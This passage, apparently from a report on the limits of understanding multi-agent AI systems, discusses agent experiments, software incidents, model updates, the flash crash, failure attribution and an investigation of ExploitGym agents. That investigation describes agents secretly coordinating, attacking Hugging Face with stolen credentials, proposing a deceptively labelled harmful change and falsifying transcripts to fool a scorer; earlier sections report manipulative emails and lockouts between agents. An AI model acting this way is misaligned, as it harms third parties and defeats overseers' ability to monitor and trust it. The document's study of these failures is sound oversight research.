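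Anyone who had seen all three instructions could have predicted a conflict, because at most one agent could succeed. How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or didn't end. An engineer who used Mythos 5 in this exact setting could reasonably forecast a truce without knowing what the agents would do to each other before it. The forecast might fail with different tasks or with agents from several companies.

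### Failures seen only between agents

Anthropic designed its experiments to study particular problems. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) took a more open approach in *Agents of Chaos*. They invited twenty researchers to interact with a small group of agents for two weeks and try to make them fail. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and had email accounts, persistent memory, control of their own virtual machines and access to a shared chat server. Most failures involved a person and one agent, but some needed two agents.

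Two agents, Ash and Flux, once seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange of messages, and their alarmed owner shut Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages to continue. The owner knew both agents well and could read what they wrote, but was wrong about why they kept exchanging messages.

The researchers then tried to create a real loop. They told each agent to respond whenever the other posted a message, adding its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During it, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a program to keep checking for new messages indefinitely. Each instruction would have been harmless alone, but together they gave the agents no reason to stop. Anyone who read both instructions could have seen that, but it would have been much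 harder to guess that the agents would start writing a protocol.

In another test, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, because the chat server labelled them with its user number. It started publishing its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash recognized the mistake but didn't step in, and Flux worked out what had happened after about six minutes. A developer testing Flux in a private conversation might never have discovered this problem, though it was easy to explain once someone had noticed the labels.

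Agents can also pass problems to each other. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash sent Flux a manipulative email to try to make Flux shut down. Ash also shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, though nobody had told it to. This gave the researcher a possible way to influence agents they had never approached, and a test of Jarvis alone would not have included the document.

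Interaction helped in other cases. An agent called Doug had learned to download research papers and explained its method to another agent, Mira. The method failed at first because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked it. They compared their machines, and Mira succeeded with a different link that Doug suggested. Neither had the whole solution at the start, since Doug didn't know how Mira's machine differed from its own.

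Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out what could go wrong, so they didn't estimate how often it would. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run. The study's cases show that testing agents one at a time will miss some failures. Researchers could explain these failures afterwards from the instructions, the messages and the way the agents were connected, so the cases aren't evidence of chaos.

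To test whether a group is unpredictable in a deeper sense, engineers could save its complete state, change one word in one message, and run both versions. They would also need to run the unchanged version several times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The wording of messages between the agents planning a product launch would probably soon differ between runs, but that matters little if the agents always agree on the same date. If the date varied, the engineers could estimate how likely each date was, but they couldn't promise the marketing department a particular one.

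## What insiders know about systems in operation

Engineers can save a group's complete state and run two versions of it only if they know what the group consists of, know which version of each model it uses, and have access to every part. In a laboratory they usually have this knowledge and access. According to the third premise, they lose both once a system is in use, because nobody knows the whole system, it keeps changing, and other companies own parts of it.

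### Where Facebook keeps a person's data

At a hearing in March 2022, a court-appointed expert, Daniel Garrie, asked two Facebook engineers what personal data the company stored in some 55 of its subsystems. The hearing was part of a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data without their consent. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, answered, "I don't believe there's a single person that exists who could answer that question" (The Intercept, 2022). He added that it would take a significant team effort. When Garrie asked how to find out which systems held data that Facebook's software had inferred about people, Zarashaw said he didn't know.

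Garrie thought someone must have a diagram. Zarashaw replied that diagrams were rare because Facebook's engineers often treated the code as its own design document. He said this had terrified him too when he joined.

The Intercept's conclusion that the engineers had described an unknowable machine is stronger than their answers support. Zarashaw said that no one person knew where the data was, and implied that several teams together could trace it. A Meta spokesperson said it was no surprise that a single engineer couldn't know where the company stored all its user data.

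Like Hardwig's 99 physicists, Facebook's specialists each knew part of the whole, but nobody had combined their knowledge. Any two of the 55 subsystems might exchange data, which makes 1,485 pairs, far too many for one person to remember. But each team could list the data its subsystem receives and sends, and a program could join the 55 lists into a map. The map would be only as accurate as the lists, which would be laborious to check. Similarly, Zarashaw said that finding out what was missing from the file of personal data that users can download would take more work than producing it had.

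Facebook also had a reason to make the search sound hard. Until the judge ruled against it in 2020, it had given the plaintiffs mostly what was in that file and argued that the rest lay outside the lawsuit. However, employees had made a similar admission in a 2021 internal document that they hadn't written for a court. They wrote that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it couldn't confidently promise not to use particular data for a particular purpose. Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data* goes well beyond that passage by describing a company with no idea where its users' data goes.

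### Why experts' picture of a system goes wrong

People who run complex software are often wrong even about systems they watch every day. In March 2017, about 20 people from a consortium that included Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare incidents that had threatened to take their services down. *Winter storm STELLA*, SNAFUcatchers' report on the workshop, opens with "Woods' theorem", named after the Ohio State researcher David Woods. It holds that as a system becomes more complex, the model that any single agent, including a person, has of it rapidly becomes less accurate. The "theorem" is an unproven rule of thumb, and it doesn't cover how accurate a team's combined model could be.

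One reason for the inaccuracy is that nobody sees the running software directly. Engineers look at screens, type commands and infer what the software is doing. In one of the incidents, a normally reliable system was very slow to start, and even simple commands on its main server took minutes. The server and the network both looked normal. The cause was Logstash, a separate program that collected records from the server and was accepting them only occasionally. Unsent records filled the server's buffer and delayed its own logging. The server also ran a program that logged every command for auditors before letting it run, so each command waited until the attempt to write to the log timed out. The engineers got the system started by shutting Logstash down, but they didn't consider a cause outside the server until late in the search.

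The sociologist Charles Perrow described systems like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see or understand at the time. It has *tight coupling* if one step follows another so fast, or with so little slack, that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Universities are complex, but a problem in one department rarely stops teaching in another because the coupling is loose. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that such systems will sooner or later have accidents that nobody foresaw, however careful the staff are.

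The slow server had both properties as well. No designer had planned for Logstash to delay the operators' typing, and no screen showed the connection. The coupling was tight because each command had to wait for the log.

Loosening the coupling gives experts time to correct their mistakes about a system, though it doesn't make the system easier to understand. In another incident, engineers changed the instructions for building a single test server. An automatic process found the new instructions and began applying them to several hundred servers, whose web software then failed to start. A few servers kept working only because their own update process was broken. The automatic process worked in stages, ten minutes apart, so the site slowed down gradually and the engineers could look for the cause while it was still running.

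In all the incidents, engineers started with only a partial understanding of the system, tested one guess after another and got it working again. This shows that people can repair a system while their understanding of it is partly wrong. The cases can't show how often experts fail, because the companies picked them and the response had limited the damage in every one. The SNAFUcatchers estimate that without engineers' continuous work, many such platforms would stop working within days, and all of them within a year.

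Experts may have less time than this with groups of AI agents. An agent can act on a strange request within seconds. A clerk who receives one on Friday afternoon might not act on it until Monday, and a colleague may spot the problem first.

### When a supplier changes a model

An accurate understanding of a system can also become outdated suddenly when part of the system changes. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines this problem when the part is a trained model. *Update opacity* occurs when experts who inspect a model can't explain, in general, why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

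This can harm even people who never understood the old version. A doctor who has used a diagnostic model for a year may know when to trust it without knowing how it works, and an update can make that experience worthless.

Suppose a retailer uses three agents to handle 1,000 refund claims a day. A scoring agent, built on a supplier's model, estimates how likely each claim is to be genuine. A payment agent pays every claim that scores above 0.8 and sends the others to staff. A third agent offers a voucher to anyone who has waited more than two days. With the old model, 700 claims a day score above 0.8. Staff can check 320 claims a day, so they keep up with the remaining 300.

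The supplier then releases a new version that is slightly more accurate but gives claims lower scores, so a claim that used to get 0.84 now gets 0.76. Only 550 claims a day now score above 0.8, so the staff receive 450 and their backlog grows by 130 a day. After five days it reaches 650 claims, about two days' work, and soon afterwards the third agent is sending out hundreds of vouchers. An investigator would probably start with the voucher agent, even though nobody has changed it.

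If the retailer has kept old claims and their scores, its engineers can run the same claims through the new version. If they find that scores near the threshold have dropped by about 0.08, they can lower the threshold to 0.72. This roughly restores the old flow of payments, but the engineers still don't know why the new version scores these claims lower. Allouah and colleagues likewise detected the change in Gemini by running the same test on both versions.

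Ferrario and Hatherley give several reasons why a user might get no useful explanation. The supplier may not have kept the records needed to compare the versions. It may have them but leave them in technical documents that the user can't get or has no time to read. Or it may send the retailer an accurate notice, such as "improved calibration", that doesn't help the retailer's staff decide what to do.

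If suppliers reported every change, users would soon stop reading the reports. Ferrario and Hatherley instead propose sorting a system's measured performance into levels. In their simplest example, accuracy is the only measure and the top level begins at 0.9, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.92 stays within the level, but a fall to 0.89 drops below it and calls for action. Suppliers would also report smaller changes that cross a threshold for mattering to users. The EU's AI Act is less fine-grained. It calls for a new assessment of a high-risk system if a change alters the system's purpose, or if the provider hadn't planned for the change and it affects compliance with the Act.

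The retailer's update would probably not be caught. A tool for scoring refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk, and an improvement in accuracy from 0.93 to 0.94 stays within the top level. The supplier also doesn't know that the retailer pays claims that score above 0.8, so it can't tell how much a drop of 0.08 matters to this customer. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that the right measures and thresholds depend on how people use the system. The retailer therefore has to test each new version on its own claims, and it needs the old version to stay available until it finishes.

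### What no single company can see

Asking the supplier doesn't always help. In one of the SNAFUcatchers' incidents, a service that hundreds of teams used to build and test software became unresponsive, and the evidence pointed to a message queue hosted by another company. That company's console showed the queue as healthy, and the company assured the team that its service wasn't at fault. The team moved to a new queue anyway and the build service recovered, but the supplier never gave the team any information that would have helped it find the cause. The recovery didn't show whether the supplier was at fault, because a new queue could also have cleared a fault the team had caused.

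Developers of AI agents often publish little that would help experts understand their systems. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what was public about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as test results and known incidents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). The missing share was 66% for agents that businesses run on enterprise platforms and 44% for chat agents. Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the underlying model, while nine had published capability scores. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had found the same imbalance a year earlier in *The AI Agent Index*.

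These figures measure what outsiders can read. A developer with a blank entry may have run extensive tests and kept them private, which would be the deliberate secrecy Burrell described. When Staufer and colleagues asked the 30 developers to check their entries, only four sent substantive comments.

The index's case about HubSpot's Breeze agents is more relevant to what insiders know. A business makes a Breeze agent by filling in HubSpot's templates, and HubSpot's software selects a model from OpenAI. The business can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't anticipate everything the business will use the agent for. Both companies are insiders, but Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

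Suppose the retailer builds its refund agents on a platform of this kind, and a customer has an agent of their own that files the claims. Four companies then hold different parts of the story:

| Company | What it can see | What it can't see by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model | What the retailer does with a score |
| Platform | The templates and the order of the steps | How the model reached a score |
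| Retailer | Its own rules, claims and payments | How the model reached a score, or why the customer's agent wrote what it did |
| Developer of the customer's agent | What its agent read and wrote | The retailer's threshold |

If customers' agents found that claims with photographs scored higher and began attaching misleading photographs, none of the four could confirm this from its own records.

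Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. This makes them easier to study, because researchers who understand those families already know something about most of the products. But an update to one family can change many companies' agents at about the same time.

How much a company can find out also depends on who makes the rules. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can inspect or change any of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace that requires members to keep records in a common format. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central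 authority governs, and the retailer may not know who runs the agent that filed a claim. Reid and colleagues warn that as agents cross these boundaries, some failures will come from interactions that no single organisation's controls can cover.

In mid-2026, few companies had deliberately built multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that organisations often had several agents but rarely connected them. Agents that dealt with the public usually had narrow tasks. When one passed a query to another, it typically included the whole original context, so little information could be lost. A firm like this can still study its own agents as a group. But consumers' agents were beginning to act as customers of these firms, so a company could become part of a multi-agent system without deciding to build one.

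### How much of the ignorance is chosen

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because people design each one for a purpose and somebody decides that it is good enough to use. Outsiders can therefore ask what the designers wanted it to do, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested it. They can also compare its inputs with its outputs, as auditors do. Kroll thinks that when a company can't account for its system, the reason is usually a choice made by people with power over it. He calls it malpractice to leave a system's results unreproducible when they ought to be reproducible.

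Kroll's argument fits Facebook well. Its engineers could have drawn diagrams, and he uses online advertising as an example, saying that a company's inability to explain why it showed someone a particular ad is a design choice. A law that required an up-to-date map of personal data, or a court that made the company pay for the team effort, could remove most of the ignorance that Garrie met. Woods' theorem would still hold, since no engineer would know the whole map, but engineers could look up what they didn't know.

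Unforeseen interactions are harder to remove than tight coupling. Kroll regards complexity as a choice too, and points out that complex aviation systems come with strong guarantees of safety. Yet aircraft are also a standard example of a system with both of Perrow's properties. Kroll and Perrow can both be right, because aviation built its safety record through decades of accident investigations and slow, carefully tested design changes. Agents built on models that change every few months have had no such period of learning. Their operators can still loosen the coupling, for instance by limiting how much money an agent may pay out in an hour.

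Loose coupling also helps with updates. If the retailer had tried the new model on only 50 of its 1,000 daily claims, it would have expected about 70 of the first 100 to score above 0.8 but seen about 55. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand such trials, so the retailer would have noticed the change after two days. In the meantime, its staff would have had only seven or eight extra claims a day, within their spare capacity of 20.

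Contracts or laws could give every customer the means to do this, by requiring suppliers to announce updates and keep old versions running for a time, but they couldn't remove update opacity completely. Kroll says that engineers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that uses randomness. But even if the retailer's engineers reproduce both scores perfectly, getting 0.84 and 0.76 every time, they still won't know why the scores differ. The supplier can't disclose an explanation it doesn't have, and to find one, someone has to be able to interpret the models.

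Kroll would answer that the retailer doesn't need such an explanation, because careful testing can show that the model is fit for its purpose. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to use the model, but it is less useful to a customer who wants to know why the retailer refused a particular claim, or to the auditor who has to tell them.

The argument depends on somebody having chosen the system for a purpose, so it is weakest when the parts have different owners. Somebody chose each agent involved in the refunds, but nobody chose the combination or tested whether it was fit for any purpose. Kroll also concedes that information about a system's design generally doesn't reach the people who need to review it. He attributes this to power rather than technology, which suggests that a law could change it. A regulator could order the four companies to combine their records of a disputed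 claim, and outside investigators have already worked from OpenAI's records of one incident.

Such an order requires knowing whom to address. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented policy of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, and six were set up to resemble ordinary browser traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. Lawmakers could make signatures compulsory, but someone running an agent to commit fraud would ignore the rule, and the retailer might mistake an unsigned agent for a person. If an honest agent signed its requests, the retailer would know which company to ask about a claim, but not what the customer had told the agent to do, which many customers would have good reason to keep private.

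## Reconstructing what a group of agents did

Even if a regulator ordered the four companies in the refund example to hand over their records, someone would still have to work out what happened. According to the fourth premise, such records are too large or too incomplete for that. Financial regulators faced the same task with interacting programs long before language-model agents existed.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

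US share prices plunged on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, and regained most of the loss within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, almost five months later.

They traced the fall to a large investor's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, such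 a program sells about 900 in the next. If the same contracts change hands twice as often, it sells about 1,800, even though there are no new buyers.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined the day's completed trades in these futures, using data that identified the account behind each trade. They found that the high-frequency firms didn't change how they traded when prices fell. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that these firms didn't set off the crash but made it worse.

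In April 2015, US authorities charged the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao with *spoofing*, which means trying to mislead other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. They alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues' data covered only completed trades, so it didn't include these cancelled orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. However, he had switched off his program minutes before the steepest fall, and in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash.

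These experts mostly agree about who traded what and when, but they disagree about what would have happened without the large seller or without Sarao. The size of the record delayed the regulators by months. The argument has lasted for years because nobody can rerun the afternoon to settle it.

### Finding the agent and the step

With a small group of AI agents, researchers can sometimes run the experiment that they couldn't run for the flash crash. *Failure attribution* means finding which agent caused a group to fail, and at which step. It was among the things that the builders interviewed by Naik and colleagues most wanted help with.

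For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), experts read more than 150 records of groups of agents at work and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme called MAST. In one type, an agent repeats a step it has already finished, and in another, it withholds information that another agent needs. Once the annotators had settled the definitions, they agreed closely about which types a record contained, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

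It is harder to say which step was to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in a benchmark called Who&When. They define blame by asking what a correction would have changed. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i,t) be the run that follows when someone replaces agent i's action at step t with a correct one. The action is a *decisive error* if

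Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the benchmark blames the earliest.

Suppose the calendar agent in the product launch writes 3 May instead of 5 May at step 12, the venue agent books that date at step 30, and a reviewing agent approves everything at step 45. If correcting any one of these steps would have saved the launch, the blame falls on the calendar agent. But suppose the marketing agent had also copied 3 May from an old draft at step 20. Correcting only step 12 or only step 20 would no longer save the launch. The reviewer's approval may then be the only decisive error, although the reviewer introduced neither mistake.

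The best method in the study used a language model to find the error in a log. It identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Random guessing in a log with four agents and 50 steps would find the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2% of the time, so the logs helped, but a developer relying on the model would still look at the wrong step about six times in seven. People found the task hard too. The three annotators each spent more than 20 hours on the logs, were unsure about a sizeable share of their answers, and had to settle some of them by discussion.

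Those percentages describe methods from early 2025, and researchers improved on them within months. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West, Weng and colleagues (2025) told a model to follow the definition more closely by proposing a corrected action and predicting how the run would then have gone. The model found the right step about 47% of the time in logs from automatically designed groups and about 29% in logs from groups that people had designed.

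A predicted correction can be wrong, but a developer who has saved the group's state can test it by rerunning the agents from that state. Because the agents' words vary from run to run, each correction needs several trials. Ten trials for each of 50 steps makes 500 reruns, which is practical for a short task but not for hundreds of agents that have worked for days.

### Three experts and 1,300 transcripts

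In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in an internal software store, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day.

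OpenAI then let three outsiders study its records during three visits to its offices, totalling six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why. It left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

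Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had cut up to send, so the board was more readable than its size suggests. The researchers identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. At ten seconds each, one person could read the messages in 175 hours, or a little over four working weeks.

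The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens each. If the average were two million, the whole set would have 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.95 billion words at three-quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours, or 65 working years of 2,000 hours each. Finishing in six eight-hour days would take about 2,700 readers, who would then have to share their findings with one another.

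The messages alone would not have been enough to reconstruct what the agents did. The agent that founded the board began by asking for help in a string of capitals that included "NO_CONSUMER". This meant that the rest of the target program never used the faulty code's output, so the agent couldn't use the weakness to get what it had to retrieve. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, but people needed the surrounding transcript. For their first two visits, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in some large project, when it was actually part of an agent's name.

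The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. In a typical *sweep*, the model read every transcript in full, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to warn a human. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, and wrote a report. The investigators ran 12 sweeps over the full set and checked selected passages themselves.

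The investigators estimate that all this used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. By the third visit, the company let them process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, processing the illustration's 2.6 billion tokens once takes six and a half minutes, so length no longer limited the investigation.

### How they checked for gaps

Reading transcripts quickly is little help if the most important ones are missing. At the start of the first visit, the investigators had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and about 200 more arrived before the visit ended. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August, the investigators offered to work with the transcripts they had if they could describe the limits of that set. OpenAI accepted, saying that a fuller set would take much longer to assemble.

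During the second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to identify each one's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced 25%. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

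OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. They used the transcripts to repeat the test on 100 new messages. An analysis agent traced 93 of the messages to the exact action that had written them. It traced six more to an agent but not to an action, usually because that part of the transcript was missing, and it couldn't trace the last one to any agent.

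Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The second figure fits the sample well. The first claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. The result is still strong, and much better evidence than an assurance from the company would have been.

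The test starts from messages on one board, so an agent that took part in the attack without using that board would be missing from both the transcripts and the sample. The investigators know that agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the software store. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Their sweeps suggested that only a small minority of messages went through outside services.

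The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Agents sometimes looked up the time while working, and a program filled in the times between these known times in proportion to the number of steps. To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 of the known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test overrepresents parts of the transcripts with many known times, so a timeline built this way is accurate enough to show that one discovery came hours before another, but not always to show which of two messages came first.

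The largest gap in the reconstruction is at the beginning. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the software store since May, during training, and OpenAI believes that the agents behind the July board were trained in that period. On 6 July, the company switched to a new copy of the store that had none of the old messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch. OpenAI reports that it kept the old copy's storage, so others may still be able to study some of those messages.

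### Records that the agents had falsified

Some agents falsified their own transcripts, a problem that investigators of an ordinary software fault rarely have to consider. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained a *spoofed* action, in which the transcript shows one command or result but something else happened on the machine. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and estimates using looser criteria were around 50%.

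In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were falsifying evidence to fool an automatic scorer, not people. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought a scorer would search their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents didn't falsify their chains of thought, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't look there. This helped the investigators a great deal, since an agent would often write plainly in its chain of thought that it was about to falsify something. Chains of thought can't always be trusted in this way, for the reasons given earlier, and agents that expected people to read their reasoning might have been more careful.

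All the spoofing that the investigators found was small and obvious, such as a test command that returned the wrong word. They can't rule out subtler cases, because successful tampering might leave no sign in the transcript. They doubt that this happened because the agents would probably have first tried something more ambitious than a test but still detectable, and the investigators saw no such attempts. This argument is sensible, but it depends on the analysis agents' ability to notice those attempts. The analysis agents' sweep for tampering missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, including one by the agent that had founded the board.

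The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that held the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete or change messages but never saw one succeed, and they consider it unlikely that the copy was seriously altered. However, they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy was made.

### AI analysts that made mistakes

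Wijk and colleagues call their analysis agents "often-unreliable" and consider relying on them one of the main limitations of the work. For one early graph, an agent overlooked a large part of the data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims didn't hold up when checked.

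The analysis agents could also mislead without getting a fact wrong. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change an innocent description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode never clearly said that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too alarming. More generally, the investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they worry that this made the agents' motives look better, and their cooperation more impressive, than they were.

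About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the investigators used to analyze the evidence. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have. They could have reduced the risk of missing one by giving the same questions to another company's model and comparing the answers, but they would have had to either send confidential transcripts outside OpenAI or run the other model inside it.

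The analysts produced well over a thousand pages for the investigators to check. These were often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the 12 sweeps, including the one on how agents organised themselves into teams. Dykstra warned of a similar problem when he wrote that software produces more than people can review.

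The authors think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but the work would have taken that researcher 65 years. The agents were well suited to some kinds of question, such as who wrote a message, because a person can check the answer by opening the transcript at that point. A claim that agents joined the attack out of loyalty to their peers takes much longer to check, because someone has to read enough of the surrounding reasoning to judge whether another explanation fits better.

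### What the investigators could conclude

The final report gives preliminary answers to all seven questions. The table below shows five of them, and the other two concern the agents' instructions and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour.

| Question | Main finding | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether other models did a small share |
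| Did the agents work together? | About 1,200 sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | How much the cooperation helped them |
| What happened, and in what order? | A timeline of the main steps from 8 to 13 July | Why many agents stopped at once early on 12 July |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked | Why some thought Hugging Face hosted part of the test |
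| Did they conceal anything? | They tried to falsify their records, and some succeeded on a small scale | Whether subtler falsification escaped notice |

Other evidence supports the outline. Hugging Face reports cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents discovering then that their credentials no longer worked. OpenAI's report, which the investigators hadn't seen before its release, gives a similar sequence of events. The two accounts differ in places. The investigators describe an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, whereas OpenAI counts 14. They may be counting different things, but a reader can't tell what each counted.

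The agents' motive is a better test of what the private records added. The transcripts showed that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers to their test themselves. They didn't dare submit them because they thought the scorer would see how they had got them, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked. Anderson, working from public evidence in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, made the obvious guess that the agents were trying to get the answers. OpenAI's report says that agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, which is closer to Anderson's view. Both motives probably played a part at different times, but for the main attack the reasoning text more strongly supports the investigators' view that the agents wanted to understand the scorer.

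Their explanation of how it began is less certain. They argue that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, which led them to the software store and then to one another. To test this by Who&When's definition of blame, someone would have to give the same agents only solvable tasks and see whether a board still appeared. The investigators couldn't run the main model at all, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. Like the economists who study the flash crash, they could explain how one event led to the next but couldn't check what would have prevented the outcome.

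OpenAI's control over the evidence is another reason for caution. It supplied every transcript, chose the dates and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording and emphasis, though they stand by the conclusions.

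Someone who doubts the fourth premise can point out that three people who had never seen these records worked out the main story in six days, tested whether their evidence was complete and found a motive that the public evidence had obscured. But these three never read most of the transcripts and depended on analysts they didn't trust, which someone could cite in support of the premise. The investigators write that they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

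The first reading is the better guide to whether the premise is true, because the premise is that nobody could reconstruct what happened, and the investigators reconstructed most of it. The second reading shows how uncertain they remained, especially about motives and anything the agents may have hidden well. Each visit also changed their account. After the second, they still didn't know how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and an earlier sweep for deception had missed the spoofing. If OpenAI had published the draft from the first visit as final, the public would have had an account with large gaps.

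Operators did much worse than investigators at understanding what the agents were doing. On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI about unusual activity, and OpenAI's staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the store and resumed its tests, but OpenAI writes that its incident-response leaders didn't then grasp the significance of the agents' messages. A record of the activity existed, and somebody had read part of it. The message board became hard to understand only after it had grown for several days.

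### What others have found since August

*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026), published two days after the reports it compares, describes the agents as having a group identity, a dialect and a hierarchy based on merit. The underlying report is more hesitant, because its authors saw coordination break down into conflicts and suspected their analysts of exaggerating how coordinated the agents were. People who read only the summary therefore get a clearer picture than the evidence supports.

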